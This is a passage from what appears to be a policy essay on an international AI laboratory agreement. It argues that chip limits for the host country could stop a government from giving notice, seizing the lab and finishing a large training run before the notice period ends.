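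This would work only if the country kept obeying the agreement after giving notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite international sanctions. A government hosting an AI laboratory could give notice and seize the laboratory on the same day. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months, long before the notice period ended.

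The licence could prevent this by limiting the number of chips. A laboratory with fewer than about 3,200 H100s would need more than a year for the same run, which would give the other members the whole notice period to respond. The host should also have few chips of its own, since a government that seized the laboratory could add its own chips to the cluster. This would probably rule out the United States and China as hosts. The limit would have to fall each year as methods improved, and at the threefold rate it would be about 1,100 chips after one year. When a country gave notice, its scientists could lose access the same day, but they would take home what they had learned. The other members should therefore assume that the country already had the laboratory's best methods.
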